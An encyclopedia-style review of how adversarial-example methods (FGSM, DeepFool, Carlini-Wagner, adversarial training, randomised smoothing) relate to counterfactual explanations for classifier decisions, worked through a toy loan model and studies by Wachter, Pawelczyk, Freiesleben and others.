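# Adversarial robustness methods in the design of counterfactual explanations

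## What counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are

A counterfactual explanation explains one decision by a machine-learning model by describing a similar input that the model would have classified differently. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. Counterfactual explanations come from research on explainable AI and mostly concern tables of data about people, while adversarial examples come from research on machine-learning security and mostly concern images. The same calculation can produce both, so defences against adversarial examples might also help design counterfactual explanations.

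Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, first proposed explaining automated decisions with counterfactuals. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and explains that it would have approved the loan at an income of £45,000. This explanation describes how the decision depends on the applicant's data, without describing the inside of the model. Wachter and colleagues expected people to use it to understand the decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. Recourse is the usual term for the changes a person can make to get that better decision.

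The classic adversarial example is a misread digit. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) describes a hypothetical postal service that uses a model to read handwritten digits from grey images of 28 by 28 pixels and pays the sender €5 for every item it misdirects. An attacker collects the money by adding a few dots around a 0, which the model then classifies as a 5 although a person still sees a 0.

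Either object can turn up in the other's home territory. The postal service's engineers could ask for a counterfactual explanation of a digit, and might learn that the model leans heavily on the lower-left stroke to tell a 6 from a 5. A loan applicant could claim two more pets than they own, if the form asks about pets and the model happens to reward them. (Where exactly the line between the two objects runs is in dispute.)

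### The objective

Training a model means adjusting its weights until its outputs fit a fixed set of data. Wachter and colleagues turn this round: they hold the weights fixed and adjust the input, by solving

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x').$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's actual data, $x'$ the candidate counterfactual, $f$ the model's output and $y'$ the output the applicant wants. The squared term is a classification loss, which is zero when the model gives $x'$ the desired output. The term $d$ is the distance between the actual and the altered data. It is a proxy for the effort of changing one into the other, so it is also called the cost. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the loss counts against the distance. In practice the algorithm solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$ and solves again, until the output is close enough to the target. Because the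 search can get stuck in a poor local solution, it starts from several random points and keeps the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

Most later methods are variations on this. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form as a loss plus $\lambda$ times a penalty on $x'$, which may be the distance or anything else the designer chooses. When the penalty is distance, a larger $\lambda$ keeps the counterfactual closer to the applicant, whereas in the 2017 version $\lambda$ multiplies the loss, so a larger value pushes the counterfactual towards approval.

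A toy bank makes the terms concrete. It scores each applicant on two features with

$$f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 12,$$

and approves anyone with a score of 0 or more. An applicant at $(1, 1)$ scores −5, so the bank refuses. The approved applicants lie on or beyond the line $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 12$, and the shortest way to a line is the perpendicular. Its length is the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector $(3, 4)$, which is 5/5 = 1, and it ends at $(1.6, 1.8)$. That point is the nearest counterfactual, at a cost of 1.

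If the distance term is the squared straight-line distance and the target score is 0, a larger $\lambda$ brings the best $x'$ closer to the line. For a fixed $\lambda$, it lies a fraction $25\lambda/(1+25\lambda)$ of the way along the perpendicular. At $\lambda = 0.04$ the applicant gets halfway, with a score of −2.5. At $\lambda = 1$ they get 96% of the way, with a score of about −0.19, which is still a refusal. No finite $\lambda$ reaches the line, so a usable implementation has to aim slightly past it or accept a small tolerance.

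The choice of $d$ matters at least as much. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score, then searched for counterfactuals using plain squared distance. The search gave race, coded as 0 or 1 in the dataset, fractional and negative values. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, some counterfactuals had a grade-point average of 8.4 or −1.6. The search tended to change the grade-point average because it has a much narrower range than the exam score, so changes to it added little to the distance. Dividing each squared change by the feature's standard deviation brought the grade-point averages back into a sensible range.

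They recommend a different distance as the default, the sum of the absolute changes, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (a measure of spread that outliers barely affect). Sums of absolute changes tend to favour solutions that leave most features unchanged. For the toy bank, if both features have the same spread, this distance selects $(1, 2.25)$, which changes only the second feature.

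### What people want from a counterfactual

Early work required a counterfactual to be valid, meaning that the model gives it the desired class, and close to the original input. Later work added more criteria. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that covers 14 methods and 18 datasets, gives a fair picture of current practice. It measures validity as the share of a method's outputs that reach the target, and closeness as Euclidean distance, combined with a count of changed categories where the data contain categories. It also measures sparsity, the fraction of features that change; a lower fraction makes the explanation simpler. The 14 methods still include the 2017 method of Wachter and colleagues, as well as CADEX, short for "constrained adversarial examples".

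Plausibility is how closely the counterfactual resembles real examples of the desired class. Altmeyer and colleagues say that loan applicants who follow the advice should end up with credit profiles like those of people who have repaid their loans. Realistic data fill only a small part, called the data manifold, of the space of possible inputs, and a small change that crosses the model's decision boundary can easily leave it. Wachter and colleagues suspected that this happens with adversarial images, and warned that a counterfactual has to come from a possible world as well as a close one. Furman and colleagues score plausibility with a separate model that estimates how probable an input is within the target class. They fit it to data labeled by the model being explained, so the score depends partly on that model.

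A counterfactual explanation is actionable if the person could make the changes it proposes. Nobody can lower their age, and telling someone to wait ten years is poor advice. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that such restrictions can leave no valid counterfactual. If the toy bank's applicant cannot change $x_2$, they need $x_1$ to rise from 1 to about 2.67. If $x_1$ also cannot go above 2, they have no recourse.

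Faithfulness, the idea that a counterfactual should reflect what the model has learned, is harder to define. Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it is probable under the real distribution of the target class, and faithful if it is probable under the distribution the model has learned for that class. A badly trained model can therefore have faithful counterfactuals that look absurd. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) instead makes plausibility part of faithfulness, and also requires the classifier to respond strongly to the change. Even a realistic edit that flips the class may not meet this requirement, because the search may have found a local quirk that doesn't represent how the classifier behaves more broadly. An absurd-looking counterfactual that matches a bad model is faithful under the first definition but not the second.

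### Attacks

An attack is a procedure for finding adversarial examples. Attacks differ partly in how they measure the size of a change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists the three usual measures: $L_0$ counts the pixels that change, $L_2$ is straight-line distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. Four attacks recur in the literature on counterfactuals.

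- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one step. It moves every feature by the same amount $\varepsilon$, up or down according to which direction raises the model's loss: $x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps of this kind, and after each one pulls the result back into the set of changes the attacker may make.
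- The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises distance plus a constant $c$ times a loss that drops to zero or below exactly when the model outputs the attacker's chosen class. A binary search looks for the smallest $c$ that works.
- DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treats the model as linear around the current input, jumps along the perpendicular to the boundary, and repeats until the class changes.

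On the toy bank, DeepFool reaches $(1.6, 1.8)$ in a single step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then lengthen the total change by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. FGSM, aimed at approval, would raise both features by $\varepsilon$ and succeed once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71.

A shift of 0.71 in each feature is large for an applicant who started at $(1, 1)$. Images have so many features that a much smaller change to each can be enough. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that the effects of many tiny changes add up in a linear model. With $n$ pixels and weights of average magnitude $m$, changing each pixel by only $\varepsilon$ can shift the score by $\varepsilon m n$. They tested this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With pixel values between 0 and 1, FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ raised the error rate to 99%.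 Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ attack made even subtler changes, and almost all of its altered digits looked the same as the originals.

### Defences

Adversarial training is the defence that matters most for counterfactuals. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state it as a problem in robust optimisation, which means choosing the solution that does best under the worst case in a stated set:

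$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Bigr].$$

The inner maximisation is an attack that looks, for each training example $x$ with label $y$, for the change $\delta$ within the allowed set $S$ that most increases the loss of a model with weights $\theta$. The outer minimisation trains the weights on the changed examples. Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the inner step. Under strong attack, their models kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The robust models had to be considerably larger than ordinary ones, because a boundary that stays away from every example is more complicated than one that only separates the classes.

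However, surviving the known attacks is only weak evidence that a model is robust. An earlier defence, defensive distillation, cut attackers' success rate from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then designed new attacks that succeeded every time. Certification avoids this problem by proving that no change within a given set can alter the prediction. For the toy bank, the distance formula is enough to prove that no change shorter than 1 can turn the applicant's refusal into an approval.

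Deep networks have no such formula. Randomised smoothing gets round this by adding random Gaussian noise to the input many times, classifying each noisy copy, and returning the most frequent class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change in $L_2$ distance this vote can withstand. They certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against any change of length below 0.5. The guarantee is probabilistic, and with the usual noise it covers only a region that extends equally in every direction. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions to other shapes, which would matter for tables, where one feature may be in pounds and the next in years.

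### What borrowing could mean

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* that popular methods from the two fields return identical or very similar answers under certain conditions. They questioned whether we want counterfactual explanations to resemble adversarial examples, and asked whether researchers could design better ones. They suggested that insights from the literature on adversarial robustness might help, but didn't name a method. They left open which of those insights carry over and whether the resulting explanations are better for the people who receive them.

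A borrowed method can act in three places. It can change the model $f$, for instance by adversarial training, and leave the search for counterfactuals unchanged. This makes sense only if the bank then uses the new model for its decisions, because otherwise the explanation describes a model that the bank doesn't use.

It can change the distance $d$. Security research offers fewer ready-made options for this. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of their three distance measures captures human perception perfectly, and Wachter and colleagues complained that the standard attacks spread small changes over many variables, which makes the resulting advice unreadable.

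Alternatively, it can add a guarantee to the explanation by requiring $x'$ to keep its class under every change in a stated uncertainty set. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) is a precedent from security research. It measures the strength of an attack by the radius around the altered input within which a smoothed classifier provably keeps giving the attacker's class. If the target class is "approved" instead, the same radius measures the slack in a piece of advice, meaning how far the input can move from the advised point and still be approved. At $(1.6, 1.8)$ the slack is zero. Moving to $(1.72, 1.96)$ increases the slack to 0.2 and the cost from 1 to 1.2.

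The word "robust" can describe either the model or the explanation. A robust model's predictions stay the same when the input changes slightly. A robust counterfactual stays valid after the bank issues it, even if the bank retrains its model, the applicant's data turn out to contain an error, or the applicant follows the advice imperfectly. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the word to the explanation, which should survive realistic shifts in the data and changes to the model. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* records another usage, in which robustness means that similar people receive similar explanations.

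Making the model robust does not by itself make its counterfactuals robust. For any model, the nearest counterfactual lies on the edge of the approved region, because reaching a point further inside would require a larger change. Adversarial training may move that edge away from the applicant, but the nearest approved point will still be on it.

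## The case that both are the same optimisation problem

The simplest argument for using research on adversarial examples to design counterfactual explanations is that finding either one is the same optimisation problem, so the methods need no adaptation. DeepFool looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its class, and Wachter and colleagues call the result "a counterfactual by a different name". They argue that, with a suitable distance measure, finding the closest possible world with a different decision is the same task as finding an adversarial example. Freiesleben also writes one objective for both, but denies that this makes the two concepts the same.

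If the two problems are the same, methods for solving one should also work on the other. Wachter and colleagues expected many attack techniques to work directly on counterfactuals, because the techniques require little more than a differentiable model, and most modern models are differentiable. The gain from borrowing these techniques may be modest, though. Their own experiments used Adam, a standard optimiser for training neural networks, and they thought any optimiser that could train the model would do about as well.

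Proofs carry over too, and I'd expect them to matter more.

For instance, the proof that no change shorter than 1 can overturn the toy applicant's refusal also proves that recourse for that applicant requires a change of length at least 1.

### The linear case

Pawelczyk and colleagues worked out when the algorithms agree for a model with a linear score, $f(x) = w^\top x + b$. They write the counterfactual problem as

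$$\min_{x'}\;(f(x')-s)^2 + \lambda\,\lVert x'-x\rVert^2,$$

where $s$ is the target score. Here $\lambda$ multiplies the distance, so a smaller $\lambda$ brings the counterfactual closer to the target.

Write $\delta = x'-x$ for the change and $m = s - f(x)$ for the gap between the target and the present score. Because the score is linear, the objective becomes

$$(w^\top\delta - m)^2 + \lambda\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2.$$

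Any part of $\delta$ at right angles to $w$ lengthens the change without affecting the score. The best $\delta$ is therefore a multiple of $w$, say $\delta = t\,w$. Substituting this and setting the derivative with respect to $t$ to zero gives

$$2\lVert w\rVert^2\bigl(t\lVert w\rVert^2 - m\bigr) + 2\lambda t\lVert w\rVert^2 = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta = \frac{m}{\lambda+\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

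DeepFool's step on the same model is

$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

If the target score is 0, then $m = -f(x)$, and the two steps differ only by the $\lambda$ in the denominator.

With two classes, the Carlini-Wagner attack minimises $c\,\max(0, -2f(x+\delta)) + \lVert\delta\rVert^2$. While the model still refuses the applicant, the gradient is $2\delta - 2c\,w$, which is zero at $\delta = c\,w$. This matches DeepFool's step when $c = m/\lVert w\rVert^2$.

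For the toy bank, $w = (3, 4)$ and $\lVert w\rVert^2 = 25$. The applicant's score is −5, so $m = 5$ for a target of 0. DeepFool moves the applicant by $\tfrac{5}{25}(3,4) = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the Carlini-Wagner attack makes the same move at $c = 0.2$. The counterfactual search moves the applicant by $(0.58, 0.77)$ at $\lambda = 1$ and by $(0.5998, 0.7997)$ at $\lambda = 0.01$. This move approaches $(0.6, 0.8)$ as $\lambda$ goes to 0.

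For $c$ above 0.2, the Carlini-Wagner attack has the same minimum as DeepFool, $(0.6, 0.8)$, although the formula $c\,w$ would move the applicant past the boundary. The attack's loss is zero once the model approves the applicant, so going further only adds distance. The squared loss in the counterfactual search flattens out near the target, so that search reaches it only in the limit.

Whether the counterfactual agrees with DeepFool also depends on the target score. If the bank aims for a score of 1 to leave a margin, the counterfactual step approaches $(0.72, 0.96)$, which ends 0.2 beyond DeepFool's point. For a target score $s$, the two points are $|s|/\lVert w\rVert$ apart.

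The October 2021 preprint gives an incorrect formula for the "optimal" weight, $\lambda = \lVert w\rVert^2/(\lVert w\rVert^2-1)$. It does not follow from the preprint's own lemma, because Pawelczyk and colleagues dropped a factor of $1/\lambda$ when inverting a matrix. For the toy bank, the formula gives a weight of about 1.04, which leaves the applicant refused with a score of −0.2. Pawelczyk and colleagues noticed that the formula can produce a negative $\lambda$, which would reward longer changes. Their 2022 published version corrects the inversion and lets $\lambda$ go to 0 instead. The error does not affect the equivalence, because the preprint still ends with the right limiting step.

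For other values of $\lambda$, Pawelczyk and colleagues prove upper bounds on the distance between the counterfactual and each adversarial example. In the linear case the exact distance is easy to find. With a target of 0, the counterfactual and DeepFool's point are

$$\frac{|m|\,\lambda}{\lVert w\rVert\,(\lambda+\lVert w\rVert^2)}$$

apart, so the methods agree more closely for applicants near the boundary. For the toy applicant at $\lambda = 1$, the distance is about 0.04. The published bound for the same case is 24, and it grows without limit as $\lambda$ goes to 0, which is exactly where the two methods become identical. Pawelczyk and colleagues found no violations of their bounds in experiments, but with bounds this loose that is weak evidence of similarity.

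### Searching among realistic inputs

Some methods in both fields use a generative model to keep their outputs realistic. An encoder $I$ compresses an input into a short code, and a decoder $G$ turns codes back into inputs that resemble the training data. The method then searches over codes instead of inputs.

Pawelczyk and colleagues compare one such method from each field. C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method, looks for the smallest change $\delta$ to the applicant's code such that the decoded result gets a different class:

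$$\min_\delta\;\lVert\delta\rVert \quad\text{such that}\quad h(G(I(x)+\delta)) \neq h(x),$$

where $h$ is the model's decision. The natural adversarial example attack (NAE) looks for the code $\tilde z$ closest to $I(x)$ whose decoded version gets a different class. Writing $\tilde z = I(x)+\delta$ turns the second problem into the first. This requires both methods to share an encoder and a decoder, and C-CHVAE to hold no features fixed, which it normally can do for protected characteristics.

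In their original forms, C-CHVAE uses a variational autoencoder as its generator, while NAE uses a generative adversarial network with a separately trained encoder. Two generators can learn different distributions of realistic applicants, in which case even a perfect search would give different answers.

Both searches try random codes at growing distances from the applicant's code, so they can return different points even with a shared generator. To limit the difference, Pawelczyk and colleagues assume that the decoder is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that moving the code by some distance moves the output by at most $L$ times as much. If the searches succeed at radii $r_C$ and $r_{NAE}$, then

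$$\lVert x_C - x_{NAE}\rVert \le L\,(r_C + r_{NAE}).$$

The reason is that each output lies within $L$ times its radius of the decoded version of the applicant. (The printed proof measures from the applicant's actual data, and so assumes that the autoencoder reproduces them perfectly. Measuring from the decoded version gives the same bound without that assumption.)

This bound keeps both outputs near the same starting point, but they can still differ. With $L = 2$ and both radii at 0.5, they can be 2 apart, on opposite sides of the applicant. The standard estimate of $L$ also grows very quickly for deep decoders. For example, it is 4,096 for a three-layer decoder with at most 32 nodes per layer and no weight above 0.5. Pawelczyk and colleagues found the bound tight when they checked it with linear encoders and decoders.

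### How closely the outputs agree

The experiments are better evidence than the bounds. Pawelczyk and colleagues used three datasets: Adult (48,842 people, predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year), COMPAS (10,000 defendants, deciding on bail) and German Credit (1,000 credit applications). On each they trained a logistic regression, which has a linear score, and a small neural network with hidden layers of 18, 9 and 3 units. They then ran the counterfactual methods and the attacks on people with an unfavourable prediction.

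They compared the results in two ways. Their match measure is the share of people for whom

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\lVert x_{CE}-x_{AE}\rVert_2 < \theta,$$

where $x_{CE}$ is the counterfactual, $x_{AE}$ the adversarial example, $d$ the number of features and $\theta$ a tolerance of 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1. All features run from 0 to 1. With 25 features and the loosest tolerance, two outputs could still count as a match if they agreed on 24 features and differed by almost half the range on the last. By this measure, the 2017 counterfactual method resembles DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, and C-CHVAE resembles NAE.

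The other comparison is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods rank the features' changes in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The table gives the averages, and its last column covers the pairs that mix a gradient-based method with one that uses a generative model.

| Data and model | 2017 method and Carlini-Wagner | 2017 method and DeepFool | C-CHVAE and NAE | Mixed pairs |
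|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.57–0.68 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.65–0.71 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Adult, neural network | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.63–0.74 |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.44–0.57 |
| German Credit, neural network | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.71–0.72 |

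The table is the best evidence for the view that the two fields solve the same problem. In every row, a counterfactual method agrees more with an attack that searches the same way than with one that searches differently. The way an algorithm searches therefore predicts its output better than whether it was designed to explain or to attack.

In theory, the correlation between the gradient-based methods should be exactly 1 for logistic regression, since they should all move along $w$, but the measured values range from 0.88 to 0.95. The shortfall probably comes from implementation details. For example, Adam rescales the step for each feature, and the Carlini-Wagner attack keeps every feature between 0 and 1.

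The correlations between C-CHVAE and NAE are probably inflated. Pawelczyk and colleagues gave NAE the same autoencoder as C-CHVAE, so they compared two searches through one generator rather than the two methods as first published. The autoencoder also reproduces each applicant's data imperfectly. If changes are measured from the actual data, both methods' changes include the same reproduction error, which raises the correlation.

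### What the agreement covers

To make the comparison fair, Pawelczyk and colleagues used $L_2$ distance throughout and let the algorithms change every feature. Both choices make the methods more likely to agree. With the distance Wachter and colleagues recommend, the toy bank's counterfactual is $(1, 2.25)$, as the previous section showed. That is 0.75 from DeepFool's point, a large difference when the nearest approval is only 1 from the applicant.

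Pawelczyk and colleagues reply that their formulas can handle both fixed features and the scaling in the recommended distance. They are right about fixed features. If the toy applicant can't change $x_2$, both methods ignore it and raise $x_1$ by 5/3. Scaling is also harmless, as long as the attack uses the same scaling. But the recommended distance also sums absolute rather than squared changes, and the formula for the counterfactual step doesn't cover that.

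A defender of the view can correctly answer that an attack using the same sum of absolute changes would also find $(1, 2.25)$, because the problems are identical when the distance, constraints and target are the same. That is close to true by definition. Several popular algorithms that researchers built separately for different purposes also give nearly the same answers under common settings, which is less obvious. This doesn't mean that every counterfactual explanation is an attack.

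Even with the same objective, two solvers may reach different local solutions on a non-linear model. These experiments used small networks, so they provide limited evidence about large models.

Pawelczyk and colleagues end by asking whether decision makers trick their own models when they issue counterfactual explanations. Their theorems can't answer this question, because the objective has no term for whether a loan applicant would repay.

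### Attack algorithms as explainers

The practical test of this view is to use an attack to explain decisions. Moore, Hammerla and Watkins (2019) did this with an ordinary gradient attack in *Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples*. Their method, CADEX, computes the gradient of the model's loss for the desired class with respect to the input features, then uses it to adjust the features until the class changes.

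Without further restrictions, this usually changes every feature, which is useless as advice. CADEX therefore ranks the features by the size of their gradient at the start and lets only the top few change. This sets a firm limit on the number of changes, whereas a penalty on absolute changes only encourages fewer changes. The user can also specify that a feature may only rise or only fall; age, for example, may only rise. To produce alternative explanations, CADEX skips the highest-ranked features and starts further down the list.

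Categorical features need special treatment because a gradient moves in small steps and an applicant can't be partly a homeowner. CADEX gives each category its own column and lets the columns take fractional values during the search. When the second-highest column for a feature passes a threshold of 0.2, CADEX switches the applicant to that category. It checks the model's decision only on a version of the applicant's data with whole categories.

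Moore and colleagues tested CADEX on the German Credit data with a network of 15 hidden neurons. They looked for ten explanations per person, allowing 5, 7 or 10 features to change, and found at least three or four for most people. The counterfactuals were much closer to refused applicants than the nearest approved person in the training data was. Moore and colleagues did not measure plausibility, so some of that closeness may have come from leaving the data manifold.

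One refused applicant was a 27-year-old woman who had been in her job for less than a year and wanted to buy a new car. In one counterfactual, she had been employed for four to seven years and wanted a used car. In another, she was a single man, and four other details were changed. For every woman the model refused, Moore and colleagues could produce a counterfactual that changed her recorded sex to male, and they concluded that the model was biased. Such counterfactuals are useful to an auditor even though the applicant can't use them as advice.

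Security researchers already knew that adversarial examples for one model often fool another trained on similar data. Moore and colleagues tested whether CADEX explanations also transfer, using a random forest, which combines many decision trees. In cases where the forest agreed with the original network, an average of 86.1% of the explanations also changed the forest's decision, and in 95.2% of cases at least one explanation per person did. This means that an attacker can succeed without knowing the target model's details, and it gives an applicant some reassurance that the advice doesn't depend on a quirk of one network.

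A comparison with SHAP, a widely used method that divides responsibility for a prediction among the features, is harder to interpret. In more than 93% of cases, CADEX changed at least one feature to which SHAP assigned no responsibility. Moore and colleagues take this as a sign that CADEX finds meaningful features that SHAP misses. The result could equally mean that the attack changed features that had little to do with the original decision.

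CADEX needs gradients, which decision trees don't have. *PermuteAttack* (Hashemi and Fathi, 2020) adapts an attack that works without them. The attack is a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of altered applicants, favours those that score best, mixes their features and makes further random changes. An altered applicant scores higher the more the model's output moves towards the desired class, and lower the more features change and the further they move.

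The original attack adds random noise, which produces impossible values in tabular data. PermuteAttack instead replaces a feature's value with one that occurs in the training data. When Hashemi and Fathi ran PermuteAttack against a random forest trained on the German Credit dataset, it changed the prediction for all 400 people in the test set, altering an average of 2.35 of the 20 features.

For one applicant with a predicted default probability of 0.63, an adversarial attack produced suggestions similar to a loan officer's advice. It found three separate routes to approval: more savings (which lowered the probability to 0.46), a salary paid into a checking account in good standing (0.42), or a guarantor (0.47).

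A counterfactual can combine individually realistic values into an unrealistic person. Hashemi and Fathi trained a second model to tell real applicants from generated ones, and only 12% of the counterfactuals passed as real. They then drew each new value from people who resembled the applicant in other respects, and 49% of the results passed a new detector trained on them. They don't report how often the detectors mistook real people for generated ones, so the two percentages may not be fully comparable. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, 2023) addresses the same problem for images by passing attacks through a diffusion model, a kind of image generator.

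Hashemi and Fathi also used PermuteAttack as an audit and as an attack, changing only which features it could alter. When it could alter only age, foreign-worker status and a combined field for sex and marital status, it changed the prediction for 105 of the 400 people, which suggested possible discrimination. An attacker would want to avoid the features a loan officer is most likely to check, so they also ran it with the three most important features (checking-account status, loan purpose and credit history) held fixed. It then had to alter 3.7 features on average.

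## The case that different aims limit what can be transferred

Freiesleben argues that two different things can solve the same optimisation problem, just as a function's slope is zero at both its peaks and its troughs. On this view, an adversarial example must be misclassified by the model, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. Because of this difference, and a smaller one about distance, Freiesleben accepts some transfers between the fields and distrusts others.

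### Two definitions

Freiesleben calls any input that the model puts in a different class from $x$ an alternative to $x$. Let $f(x')$ be the class the model predicts for $x'$, and $t(x')$ its true class, usually the one that human experts would give it. Then:

- an alternative $x'$ is a counterfactual to $x$ if no other alternative is closer to $x$;
- an alternative $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if $d(x,x')<\varepsilon$ and $f(x')\neq t(x')$.

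An attacker chooses $\varepsilon$ and doesn't need the smallest possible change. Attackers may prefer a larger one, because examples well beyond the boundary transfer better to other models. A counterfactual, however, has to be the nearest alternative because its purpose is to show what the decision depended on. Suppose a bank's model ignores gender, and a woman it refused is told that she would have been approved if she earned more and were a man. The model would also approve a woman with the same higher income, who is closer to the applicant, so the change of gender is unnecessary and makes gender look like a cause of the refusal.

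Freiesleben considers closeness a less important difference than misclassification. An explanation can still be useful if it misses the nearest alternative, but an altered input is not an attack if the model classifies it correctly.

To show that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are different concepts, Freiesleben imagines a perfect image classifier, which gives the true class to every image that has one. This model still has counterfactuals. For an image of a 3, the search might return a similar-looking 9. But the model never misclassifies an image, so it has no adversarial examples. Because it outputs "3" for every image that people read as a 3, any counterfactual for a 3 must also be changed visibly enough that people no longer read it as a 3.

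A counterfactual can also be an adversarial example when the model is imperfect. If the toy bank's line is in the right place, the refused applicant's nearest counterfactual, $(1.6, 1.8)$, is a correct approval. Suppose instead that experts would approve only people for whom $3x_1+4x_2$ is at least 13. The model still approves $(1.6, 1.8)$ but the experts would not, so the counterfactual is also an adversarial example for any $\varepsilon$ above 1.

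Freiesleben's first preprint, *Counterfactual Explanations & Adversarial Examples* (2020), included a proof that every adversarial example is a counterfactual, and Altmeyer and colleagues still describe the view that way. The claim is false under the definitions published in 2022, because an adversarial example need not be the nearest alternative.

### Whether a person can understand the change

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that finding a counterfactual explanation and finding an adversarial example are formally equivalent problems. They are puzzled that the same calculation gives clear advice about a loan but a baffling failure on an image.

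Wachter and colleagues had argued that adversarial examples fail to explain a model's decisions because of the distance measures the attacks use and because the images don't come from a possible world. Browne and Swift reject both reasons. Other researchers have fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel, and the result was no more explanatory. People have also printed adversarial images, photographed them with poor cameras and fooled the model again, so such images can exist in the real world.

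Browne and Swift argue that the changed features must mean something to the person receiving the explanation. People understand income and grade-point averages and can argue about whether a bank should use them, but the redness of one pixel explains nothing. They propose searching among the network's internal features instead. In their invented example, an image labeled "building" would have been labeled "car" if a hidden neuron that responds to hubcaps had been more active. This requires neurons with stable meanings. In 2020 they could point to only a few, and they also described one that responded to cats, foxes and cars. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) takes a related approach, attacking a low-dimensional representation of the image instead of its pixels.

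Freiesleben replies that meaning can't define the difference, because some researchers have produced understandable counterfactuals for images without using the model's higher-level concepts, and others have designed attacks specifically for tabular data. The tabular attacks support his argument less than they seem to, because they change features that experts consider irrelevant and so also depend on what the features mean to people.

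The thought experiment of the perfect classifier is stronger. Browne and Swift leave error out of their formal definition, but they informally describe adversarial examples as inputs that the network misclassifies, so Freiesleben seems right about the definition. But Browne and Swift mainly wanted to know why some outputs explain a decision and others don't, and correctness does not explain that difference well. Teaching slides from Interpretable Machine Learning, *Adversarial Examples and Counterfactual Explanations*, use the loan applicant with two more pets as an example of both an adversarial example and a counterfactual explanation. The change is easy to understand, even though it wins approval for a bad reason.

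Browne and Swift also question the idea of a true class. They argue that when an institution uses a model to decide on loans or parole, the decision itself settles the outcome, so there is no independent truth to compare it with. If so, lending has no adversarial examples under Freiesleben's definition, which covers only inputs that have a true class. A bank could answer that whether someone repays is a fact, although it observes this only for people it has approved.

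Freiesleben concedes that true classes are often unknown or hard to obtain, and suggests a causal test instead, under which an adversarial example would be a small change to causally irrelevant features that alters the prediction. The two-pets example would then count as adversarial without anyone having to decide whether the applicant deserves the loan. But the test needs at least some causal knowledge, and Freiesleben doubts that causal models are the right way to describe pixels.

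### Verdicts on particular transfers

Freiesleben sees no conceptual problem with using gradient-based solvers from the attack literature to find counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues suggested, but three other transfers look doubtful.

Sensitivity analysis uses the model's gradient at the input to step towards the boundary. Freiesleben objects that this is not guaranteed to find the nearest alternative, and gives CADEX as an example. The excess can be small, as when FGSM moves the toy applicant a distance of 1.01 and the nearest approval is 1 away. But FGSM changes every feature by the same amount, so with $n$ features the change can be up to $\sqrt n$ times as long as necessary. If there are 25 features and the score depends almost entirely on one of them, the change is nearly five times as long as it needs to be, and the advice includes 24 changes that hardly matter.

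The ordinary counterfactual search has no such guarantee on a non-linear model either, so the objection distinguishes better solvers from worse ones rather than attacks from explanations. The objection is also weaker under Freiesleben's own terminology, in which any alternative counts as a "contrastive explanation" if someone presents it understandably alongside the original, even if it isn't the nearest.

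Attackers who can't see inside a model often train a substitute, called a surrogate, and attack that. Freiesleben is wary of explaining decisions this way, because an explanation has to be faithful to the model that made the decision, while an attack only has to succeed. In the transfer test by Moore and colleagues, using their network as a surrogate for the random forest would have produced explanations that failed on the forest about 14% of the time, even among people for whom the two models agreed. Querying the real model would catch those failures, but it wouldn't show whether the remaining explanations were the nearest ones.

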